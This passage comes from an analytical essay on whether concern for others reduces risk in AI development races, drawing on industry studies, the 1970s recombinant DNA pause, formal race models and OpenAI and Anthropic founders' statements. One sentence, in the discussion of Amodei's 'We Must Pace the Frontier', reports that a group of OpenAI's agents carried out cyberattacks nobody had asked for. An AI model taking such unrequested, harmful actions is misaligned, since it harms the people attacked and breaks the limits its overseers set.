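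Duggan's result is good evidence that non-profits respond more to financial incentives when their neighbours do. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the payments encouraged hospitals to take poor patients, which is not misconduct.

A study of liver transplants comes closer to testing altruism under competition. Patients in intensive care used to get priority for a liver. Jason Snyder found in 2010 that non-profit transplant centres with competitors nearby had put patients in intensive care unnecessarily. When a new rule ended this priority in 2002, the use of intensive care fell most in areas with several centres.

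The doctors may well have exaggerated out of concern for others. Each wanted to save her own patients, and an honest doctor's patients would have lost their places to the patients of a doctor who exaggerated. According to Bennett and colleagues, the exaggerations largely cancelled out, so livers went to much the same patients as if everyone had been honest. An AI developer that feels responsible for its own users or country could likewise cut back on safety for their sake and leave no one better off.

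### A pause before there was much money in it

In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped some of their most exciting research. Early that decade they had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that the altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

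Laboratories appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

The scientists who proposed the pause made a real sacrifice for safety, since several of them led the field and gave up time in which they could have made discoveries. Berg had already postponed his own experiment with a tumour virus. But the scientists also had selfish reasons to be careful. They and their staff would have been the first exposed to a dangerous microbe, and an accident could have brought much harsher regulation.

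Commercial rivalry was very weak during the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, so the university thought it might be worth money, but no company stood to lose customers by waiting. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded in 1976, after the pause had ended. Berg later wrote that most of the scientists worked in public institutions and could speak freely, which he thought would be much harder once so many had ties to business. Academic rivalry was strong, but the request to pause went to everyone, so those who complied did not expect to be overtaken.

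Scientists found restraint harder once the race to make human insulin in bacteria began. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. This is only one incident, but the team broke rules that its own profession had helped design two years earlier.

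### Which pattern fits frontier AI?

AI developers are in a similar position to Flammer's manufacturers when customers notice their failures. If an AI system deletes a business customer's files or gives false information to that customer's clients, the customer can see the damage and switch to a rival developer. Competition therefore probably makes developers more careful about failures of this kind.

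Customers can see some precautions and dislike them. A user whose chatbot refuses a borderline request may try another chatbot, just as a driver may try another garage. The comparison is closest for free chatbots, because their developers can't cut the price to make up for the refusal. New developers with few customers may be the most tempted to relax their rules, as new garages were.

Rare harms to third parties are more like credit ratings and protein structures. Suppose a developer spends three extra months checking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its customers can't tell whether the checks worked, because in most years no attack would have happened anyway, but they notice that a rival's model came out first.

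The incentives for AI developers are worse than in either of those fields in two respects. Companies default on their debts every year, so investors can eventually compare ratings with results, whereas a developer could neglect a one-in-a-thousand risk for decades without anything going wrong. Deaths caused by a release also can't be undone, while a biologist can redo a poor protein structure for $120,000.

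Competition had mostly modest effects in these studies, but that is less reassuring for AI than for car emissions. Air pollution is the sum of what many cars emit, so the air gets only slightly worse if garages wrongly pass one more of every 100 failing cars. An AI catastrophe could come from a single developer, so the average developer's care matters less than that of the most careless developer with a dangerous model.

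## How much does concern for others reduce risk in models of an AI race?

None of those industries has faced a danger that could ruin every competitor at once. Economists and philosophers have studied that case with mathematical race models, in which rivals trade safety against the chance of being first or ahead. Developers in these models already have a selfish reason to be careful, because a disaster would hurt them too. Concern for others adds to that reason. How much it adds in these models depends on how many developers share the concern and whose mistakes can cause the disaster.

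### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. The losers' level of safety doesn't affect this probability because the losers never finish their AIs.

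A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − g. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − g, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until the second team is indifferent between the two:

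s − g = (1 − e)s, so s = g/e

If g/e is more than 1, the leader is completely safe. The third column of the table gives the risk of disaster when the gap is 0.1. The last two columns give the average risk over all possible gaps, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formula and assuming that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Enmity, e | Leader's safety when g = 0.1 | Risk when g = 0.1 | Average risk, two teams | Average risk, five teams |
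|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% | 42% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

In a close race, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes only ten percentage points of risk, while reducing it to 0.1 removes all the risk. If the teams are exactly level, the leader takes no precautions unless enmity is zero. This extreme result comes from the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach this point gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the other. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game similarly tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices.

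Enmity depends partly on a, the developer's concern for others. Let P be the winner's prize and H the harm that a disaster would do to other people, both in dollars. Compared with a disaster, a developer's own success is worth P + aH to it, and a rival's safe success is worth aH. Setting the first of these to 1 gives

e = P/(P + aH)

Suppose that the prize is $1 trillion and a disaster would cost other people $90 trillion. A developer that values each dollar of other people's losses at 10 cents has an enmity of 0.1, so two such developers with a capability gap of 0.1 would run no risk of disaster. If they valued each dollar at one cent, their enmity would be 0.53 and the risk would be 81%. This calculation assumes that developers expect the public to do equally well whichever of them succeeds. A developer that distrusts its rivals may have a high enmity because it cares about other people.

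Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the second team's. A leader that cares about others must still cut its safety to stay ahead of a selfish rival close behind. If the second team cares about others, even a selfish leader can be careful, because nobody will try to overtake it.

Developers could also reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. If the developers valued these donations as much as their own profits, a pledge of 80% would lower an enmity of 0.5 to 0.1. In a race with a gap of 0.1, the risk would fall from 80% to zero. But if they thought the donations were worthless, the pledge would shrink the values of winning and losing by the same proportion, and they would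 race as before. The pledge therefore works only if developers value the causes and trust the winner to keep its word, even though the winner may by then be powerful enough to ignore a court.

### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

The losers' precautions matter if their systems can also cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every developer ends up with a working system. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its system, x. A looser system is more powerful but more dangerous, and the probability of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest system. If there is no catastrophe, the first of two developers wins the competition with probability

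x₁ᵏ/(x₁ᵏ + x₂ᵏ)

Here k measures how much a small advantage raises a developer's chance of winning. When k is 30, a developer whose system is 1% looser than its rival's has a 57% chance, and one whose system is 10% looser has a 95% chance.

In Polborn's model, a developer values winning at π, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1. The more a developer cares about the people a catastrophe would hurt, the lower its π. Polborn gives the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, as an example of someone with a π of zero. When Compton first heard that a bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later decided he could accept a risk of about three in a million.

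A developer with stricter rules than its rival is less likely to win and protects nobody, because the rival's looser system sets the risk. If winning is worth anything to it, it therefore loosens its rules until they match. Every developer ends up with the same restrictions, and the one with the highest π determines how loose they are. When the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to x, the lowest risk at which nobody wants to loosen further is

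1/[1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(kπ)]

where N is the number of developers and π is that of the most reckless one. With two developers and a k of 30, the results are:

| First developer's π | Second developer's π | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 7% |

In the second row, one developer cares ten times as much about avoiding a catastrophe as it did in the first, but the risk is the same. When both developers have a π of 0.1, meaning each thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, they still accept a 42% risk because a small advantage matters so much. If a small advantage mattered less, with a k of 3, the risk would be 7%.

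One developer's concern can therefore make a difference in Armstrong and colleagues' model but not in Polborn's. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits a technology so powerful that the first system built makes all the others irrelevant, while Polborn's fits a world in which several developers have dangerous systems at about the same time. Polborn's assumption seems closer to the present industry, since leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei.

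Polborn's result also depends on the careful developer being free to loosen its rules later. Suppose it could irrevocably limit itself to a 10% risk. With a k of 30 and a π of 0.1, its rival would do best to accept a risk of only about 11%, because that would already give the rival a 95% chance of winning. The careful developer would probably lose, but both would be far less likely to die in a catastrophe. Even a selfish developer would prefer that outcome to the 42% risk.

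### Does adding developers make the race more dangerous?

Economists disagree about how much concern for others reduces risk in an AI race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

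In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, two developers are the worst case. With a k of 30 and a π of 0.1, the risk falls from 42% with two developers to 39% with three and 32% with five. With more rivals, loosening the rules slightly is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as fatal to the developer. Adding a developer also adds no new source of danger, because the model counts only the loosest system. That assumption is hard to defend if each new developer might make its own mistakes or choose its rules differently. In both models, a single developer is safer than two, but merging five developers into two would raise the risk in Polborn's model and lower it in the other.

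Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the market has more than a certain number of firms, they may race even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

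The result suggests that a selfish company could sincerely warn that AI is dangerous, ask for industry-wide rules, and keep building as fast as it can, even though this behaviour might look hypocritical or altruistic. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want such rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The model also implies that if a firm could credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals would slow down too, which could leave all of them better off.

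### Racing and pacing over time

Developers in the models above choose their precautions once, but real developers watch one another and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. Safety, which includes research and institutions, advances at a constant speed, v, between 0 and 1. Once either firm's capability passes the level that safety has reached, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

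Both firms earn profits throughout. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at a lower rate β when its rival advances at full speed. In the simplest version, the yearly disaster rate λ is the same no matter how far capability has moved beyond safety. A firm that races always advances at full speed, while a firm that paces lets capability advance only as fast as safety, although it may first catch up if it has fallen behind.

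If both firms slow from full speed to v, each gives up (1 − v)(α − β) of its yearly profit growth. If only one slows, it gives up more, (1 − v)α, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. These two amounts divide the possible disaster rates into three ranges. The table uses invented values of 0.3 a year for α, 0.2 for β and 0.5 for v.

| Yearly disaster rate, λ | What can be an equilibrium | Reason |
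|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not lasting pacing | Even if both firms slow down, each loses more growth than the extra safety is worth to it |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing | Each firm wants to do what the other does |
| Above 15% | Pacing, but not perpetual racing | A leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races |

The firms in this model care only about profit, so mutual restraint doesn't require altruism if the danger is large enough. Faster safety progress also helps. If v rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the growth lost to pacing falls by half, as do both cutoffs.

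In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leading firm could slow until its rival catches up, but the rival will race whatever happens. Slowing would lower the leader's value by only about 1.5%. A purely selfish leader would still race, but even slight concern for the people it would protect in the meantime might be enough to make it slow down.

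Fudenberg and Koh remark that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. A short calculation shows how much easier. Let W be the company's value when both firms pace, and suppose that H, the harm to others from a disaster, grows in proportion to the company's profits. The lower cutoff then becomes

(1 − v)(α − β)/(1 + aH/W)

If the company is worth $1 trillion, a disaster would cost others $90 trillion and a is 0.1, the cutoff falls from 5% a year to 0.5%. At any disaster rate between 0.5% and 5%, two caring firms could sustain pacing where two selfish firms could not. Both would need to care, since either could end the pacing by racing. Even if both cared, a firm that expected its rival to race might race too.

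### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Developers often have stronger AI models than the public can see. Fudenberg and Koh study a version of their model in which a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time and then affects both profits and risk. A firm that secretly speeds up during this time builds a lead, which it keeps after its rival finds out and starts racing too. The longer progress stays hidden, the more a firm can gain by breaking its promise.

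In the numerical example, firms that discount future profits by 15% a year could sustain pacing at a 10% disaster rate even if progress stayed hidden for more than five years. At a 6% disaster rate, progress could stay hidden for at most about a year, and at 5.5%, about six months. Below 5%, firms could not sustain pacing even if they discovered each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies, such as the non-profit METR, could help by revealing progress earlier.

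In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is safer when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this ignorance lowers the average risk from 67% to 50%. With an enmity of 0.5, it lowers the risk from 42% to zero. A team without this information expects to gain less by cutting safety than a team that knows the race is close. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they can't use information to enforce an agreement. Frontier developers release new models several times a year and respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether pacing would last.

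*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines firms that can't restart once they stop. It finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can't monitor each other perfectly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

### Letting a rival test the product

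Competition can delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a product immediately or spend a period testing it. Releasing the product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later.

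Suppose that tests detect every fault, and that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20% chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns a total of 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs 5 in liability. The second period counts as much as the first. A firm that releases alone in the first period can expect to lose 0.2 in that period, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If both firms release immediately, they share the market and each can expect to lose 0.1.

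If a firm that releases early would keep 60% of the market, its expected gain over an equal split is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so both firms wait. If it would keep 80%, the gain is 0.24, and both release immediately even though they would earn more if both waited. At 70%, the gain is 0.16, so releasing early is worthwhile only if the rival does too. Choi and colleagues describe this last case as a race driven by the fear of missing out.

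Concern for others can stop such a race. Suppose an unsafe product would cause a further 20 in harm that the firm doesn't pay for, and the firm counts a tenth of this as its own loss. This adds 2 to the 5 it would lose anyway, so it acts as if an unsafe product would lose it 7. A firm that releases alone then expects to lose 0.6 in the first period, or 0.3 if its rival releases too, so both firms wait even if an early firm would keep 80% of the market. But a caring firm would also count customers' gains from getting a safe product sooner, which would make it less willing to wait.

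When tests are poor and the two products are similar, a rival's release is the most informative test available. Each firm may then wait for the other to release first, and Choi and colleagues find that this can leave fewer early releases than would maximise the firms' combined profits. A late release can therefore look like restraint when the company is waiting for its rival's customers to discover the faults.

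### How much risk comes from wanting to win?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the reasons companies race. It models three companies from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but delays the company's profits and reduces its chance of winning a commercial prize.

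Gan assumes that if the companies race, they spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These assumptions come partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the companies instead follow a shared rule that maximises their combined payoff, development takes 69 months and the risk is 6%.

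Two incentives explain the difference. Each company wants to win the prize, although one of them will win it however fast they all go. Each also ignores the losses that its speed may inflict on the other two. The table shows what happens when Gan removes these incentives. The second column shows how much a month's delay must reduce risk before a company will accept it, in percentage points of cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly disaster rates).

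| Incentives | Reduction required for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both incentives | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Companies count one another's losses as their own | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither incentive (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

In the second row, each company counts its rivals' losses but not the public's. Even this narrow concern for others cuts the risk by more than half, and removing the competition for the prize cuts it further. Gan attributes 91% of the difference to that competition if the calculation removes the prize first and 39% if it removes the prize second, for an average of 65%. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

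The more a company cares about the harm a catastrophe would do to the public, the smaller the reduction in risk it requires before accepting a delay. In the earlier example, suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, the harm to others is $90 trillion, and a is 0.1. The company then treats a catastrophe as ten times as bad as its own loss alone, so it requires a reduction of only about 0.8. If all three companies felt this way, the risk would be a little over 12%. To match the result of the common rule without such a rule, they would have to treat a catastrophe as 33 times as bad as their own loss. This calculation ignores any wish to bring the benefits of advanced AI to people sooner.

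One company's concern reduces risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If a single company slows to the pace that the common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three. In Gan's model, unlike Polborn's, each company adds its own share of the danger, so one careful company still lowers the risk somewhat.

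Adding companies also raises the risk, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes here that an extra company adds danger only by changing how fast the companies go. If each extra company brings its own danger, companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

The exact percentages deserve little confidence. Gan set the strength of the competition for the prize so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research, so the apparent importance of this competition is partly a result of that choice. The benefit of delay also depends on how much safety research achieves in each extra month. If the research achieved nothing, the companies would have no reason to slow down, even under a common rule.

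### What if there is no finish line?

Some of these models may exaggerate the value of coming first. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that competition in AI has no finish line. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their evidence comes from companies. Competitors copy new ideas quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Customers can switch between AI models, and many care about price and speed as well as intelligence.

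Choi and colleagues are less sure that leads are so brief. A company with more users collects more data to improve its models, an AI that writes good code can help build its successor, and customers may find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. Arbel and Tokson accept that an AI that can improve itself could create a lasting lead, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it.

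Armstrong and colleagues' formula applies much less to a race without a finish line, since a team that finishes second can try again. The same is true of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of a race to reach AGI first. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms no longer rush to release if releasing early gains them no extra market share, but they still have a reason to wait for a rival to test the product.

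Polborn's result holds even without a single winner, because the prize can be a market that all the developers share. As long as looser rules earn a developer a larger share, one careful developer still can't reduce the risk on its own. Fudenberg and Koh's results also hold, because the firms they model earn profits continuously and none ever wins outright. Anthropic's dependence on revenue from its newest models suggests that even a brief lead can be valuable in such a market.

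Gan's model is in between. It ends when AI surpasses human scientists, but the first company to get there doesn't always win the prize. If arriving early matters half as much as in the main version, the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Leaks and copying partly have this effect, but a company that expects to stay ahead for even a few months still gains something by going faster.

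A race can be dangerous even if its prize is imaginary, because developers act on what they believe. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race encourages developers to race and gives companies that neglect safety an excuse.

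## Can concern for others make a developer race harder?

Concern for the public may make a developer go faster if it thinks a more careless company would otherwise build the technology first. It would then see delay as harmful, rather than merely useless as in the replacement argument, because delay hands the lead to someone worse. D in the rule from the first section is then negative, so the more the developer cares about other people, the less willing it is to wait.

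### Founders who wanted to get there first

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up-style pay. OpenAI was announced that December.

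Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk warning of the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, the Google-owned AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, told Musk that they too feared Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship, according to *OpenAI Email Archives*. They then objected, on the same grounds, to any structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

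These emails are better evidence of motive than press releases, since the writers probably didn't expect the public to read them. But Altman was writing to Musk, whom he soon wanted on OpenAI's board, and he may have chosen an argument that would appeal to him.

OpenAI made the argument official in its 2018 charter, which said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project. Someone who races only to protect the public should be glad to lose to an equally careful rival, so the promise fits an altruistic motive. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough. In April 2026 Altman published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026)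 describes as less focused on future AGI. They leave out the promise, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August.

Anthropic's main argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was that safety research needs frontier models. Amodei later put more weight on rivals. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable".

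Eight months later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He still thought that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, and he wanted governments and rival companies to coordinate the slowdown.

Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, read the January essay as a commitment to race because others would go ahead regardless (*On The Adolescence of Technology*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in that position would want to stay at the frontier whether or not its leaders cared about anyone else.

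### When does a delay lower the total risk?

Suppose that two developers are racing and only the first system to be finished can cause a disaster, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Let w now stand for the careful developer's chance of finishing first, o for the risk that its own system would cause a disaster, and r for the same risk from its rival's system. The total risk is

wo + (1 − w)r

A delay for extra safety work cuts the developer's own risk by d, but it also takes q off its chance of finishing first. If the rival carries on exactly as before, the total becomes

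(w − q)(o − d) + (1 − w + q)r

Subtracting one from the other shows that the delay lowers the total risk if

(w − q)d > q(r − o)

The left side is what the public gains from the careful developer's safer system if that developer still wins, and the right side is what the public loses because the more dangerous rival is now more likely to win.

In the table, which uses invented figures, the developer starts with a 50% chance of finishing first, and the delay would cut its own risk by two percentage points.

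| Rival's risk | Own risk | Chance of winning lost by delaying | Total risk without delay | Total risk with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| 12% | 10% | 10 points | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 13% | 10 points | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 2 points | 15.0% | 14.2% |

In the first row, the delay raises the total risk by 0.2 percentage points. If a disaster would cost other people $90 trillion, D is −$180 billion, so even a developer with no commercial interest in winning should release on time. If the rival's risk is actually 12%, the same delay lowers the total risk by 0.6 points, and D is +$540 billion. When the developer's own risk is 10%, the delay raises the total risk only if the rival's risk is above 18%.

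The third row shows that a developer can make the same mistake by being too confident about its own system. If it believes its risk is 10% but the true figure is 13%, it should wait. The last row gives the developer a longer lead, so waiting only slightly reduces its chance of winning. The rival's system would then have to be 48 percentage points riskier than the developer's before rushing could protect anyone. A long lead therefore weakens this argument, as it does the replacement argument.

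The argument also depends on the race having one winner. If both systems come into use and either can cause a disaster independently, the total risk in the first row is 28% without the delay and 26.4% with it. The delay reduces the risk from the developer's own system and leaves the rival's unchanged, so the total falls. This case seems closer to the present industry.

### Beliefs about a rival are easy to bend

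A developer has to guess how dangerous its rival's unreleased system is, and a high guess gives it a reason to do what its investors already want. Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia (2010), in *Conveniently Upset*, tested whether people think worse of others when it suits them. Participants each earned ten tokens by completing short tasks. In each pair, one player, the allocator, could then take some of the other's tokens. The other player, the seller, chose whether the experimenters would buy all the tokens at a high price or at a low one, which left both players with less for their tokens but came with a private payment to her.

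The researchers allowed some allocators to take up to eight tokens and others only two. The sellers didn't know this, so it couldn't affect their choices. Each allocator then guessed what share of sellers had accepted the private payment, with a substantial reward for guessing correctly. Those who could take more tokens took more and, despite the reward for accuracy, were also more likely to believe that sellers had behaved badly. In the version published in 2015, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues conclude that people avoid altruism by distorting their beliefs about how altruistic others are. Another explanation is that allocators who took more tokens inferred from their own behaviour that people are greedy.

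AI developers have more room for this error, because nobody rewards them for judging a rival accurately and most of the evidence is secret. If two developers' systems each carry a 12% risk, each developer might estimate its own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%. With the odds in the first row, each would hurry to protect the public from the other, although a delay by either would lower the total risk by 0.8 percentage points. OpenAI's founders set out to stay ahead of Google. A few years later, members of the team that led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI, and at most one of the two can be the more careful company that needs to stay ahead of the other.

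A developer's good record might also make it less careful, through the moral licensing that Bartling and colleagues suggested as an explanation for lapses in their experiment. The evidence for this effect is mixed. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants. Each experiment compared the later behaviour of people who had first done, recalled or imagined something good with that of other people. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found no licensing when nobody was watching (an effect of −0.01 standard deviations), but an effect of 0.51 when people knew that others could see their choices.

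That second figure is uncertain because it rests on 11 results from 546 people, and plausible values range from 0 to 0.79. Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour rather than a lack of good behaviour. If licensing works through reputation, as Rotella and colleagues think, it is more likely at a company the public already regards as careful, because observers may forgive its lapses. But these experiments tested individuals, and none shows that a company's earlier caution makes it careless later.

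### What a careful company can do at the frontier

The inequality above leaves out anything a careful developer does to make its rivals safer. In the first row of the table, if the careful developer's example cut the rival's risk from 20% to 18%, the total risk would fall by one percentage point, five times as much as the delay would have added.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases his case for Anthropic on influencing other developers, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish safety methods that rivals could adopt and show that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He thinks the strategy works best for a company in the lead, but still works to some extent for one that isn't.

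Rivals do sometimes follow a developer's lead. When Amodei announced in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Altman said that OpenAI would too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This is good evidence that a frontier company can spread a practice, at least one that is much less burdensome than a long delay.

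Anthropic also claims to have influenced the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to disclose more about safety, and he now wants binding tests before release. Lawmakers may well listen more to a company that builds the technology, but other people supported these laws too, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic added. A company can also use its influence to weaken rules. Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of arguing against modest measures, including SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety.

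Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported the argument that safety research needs access to the most capable models. In *Core views*, Anthropic's researchers argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety methods can't work on small models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. *The Checklist*, by an Anthropic safety researcher, says the company's safety work depends on access to frontier technology.

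This is a strong reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but a weaker reason to build the next one quickly. Amodei thinks that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from such simple models, whereas they could usefully spend an extra year or two studying today's. Researchers could also study another company's model, if that company let them. Anthropic's answer is that somebody must also put the findings into real products quickly, and that making the products helps with this.

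### Does another careful company speed everyone up?

Amodei concedes that a company at the front also accelerates the whole field. The table leaves out this effect because the rival's conduct is held fixed. Suppose an established developer with no serious competitor would take its time and run a 12% risk. A more careful company then enters the race, with a 10% risk and an even chance of winning. The established developer responds by hurrying, which raises its own risk to 20%. The newcomer's entry has increased the total risk from 12% to 15%, yet it can truthfully say that it is the safer of the two and that the risk would rise to 20% if it left and its rival kept hurrying.

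Nobody can observe how DeepMind would have behaved without OpenAI, or OpenAI without Anthropic. DeepMind did react to OpenAI's founding. Transformer quotes Altman saying that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it. Some of the people who worried most about AI also helped it advance. Anthropic recounts that several of its future founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that developers could make AI predictably smarter by making it larger. Others would probably have found these laws before long, but nobody knows how much later.

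Anthropic has tried to limit its effect on the pace of AI development. It generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable, and it used the first version of Claude, trained in 2022, for safety research before releasing it to the public. But a successful product shows rivals and investors what is possible, even if its maker publishes nothing about how it works.

Rivals may also respond to a delay. In the first row of the table, the delay would lower the total risk after all if it led the rival to cut its own risk by more than a third of a percentage point. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and Gan's both predict that rivals slow down somewhat when one company credibly does. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the laggard may instead sprint to catch up when the leader pauses. In that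 model, the laggard stops sprinting once it takes the danger more seriously, but cutting its supply of chips does not stop it.

### The physicist who left

Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is apt because many of the project's scientists also joined to keep a worse power from being first. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of them. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes Rotblat's later account of convincing himself that only an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one. He never meant the Allies to drop theirs, even on Germany.

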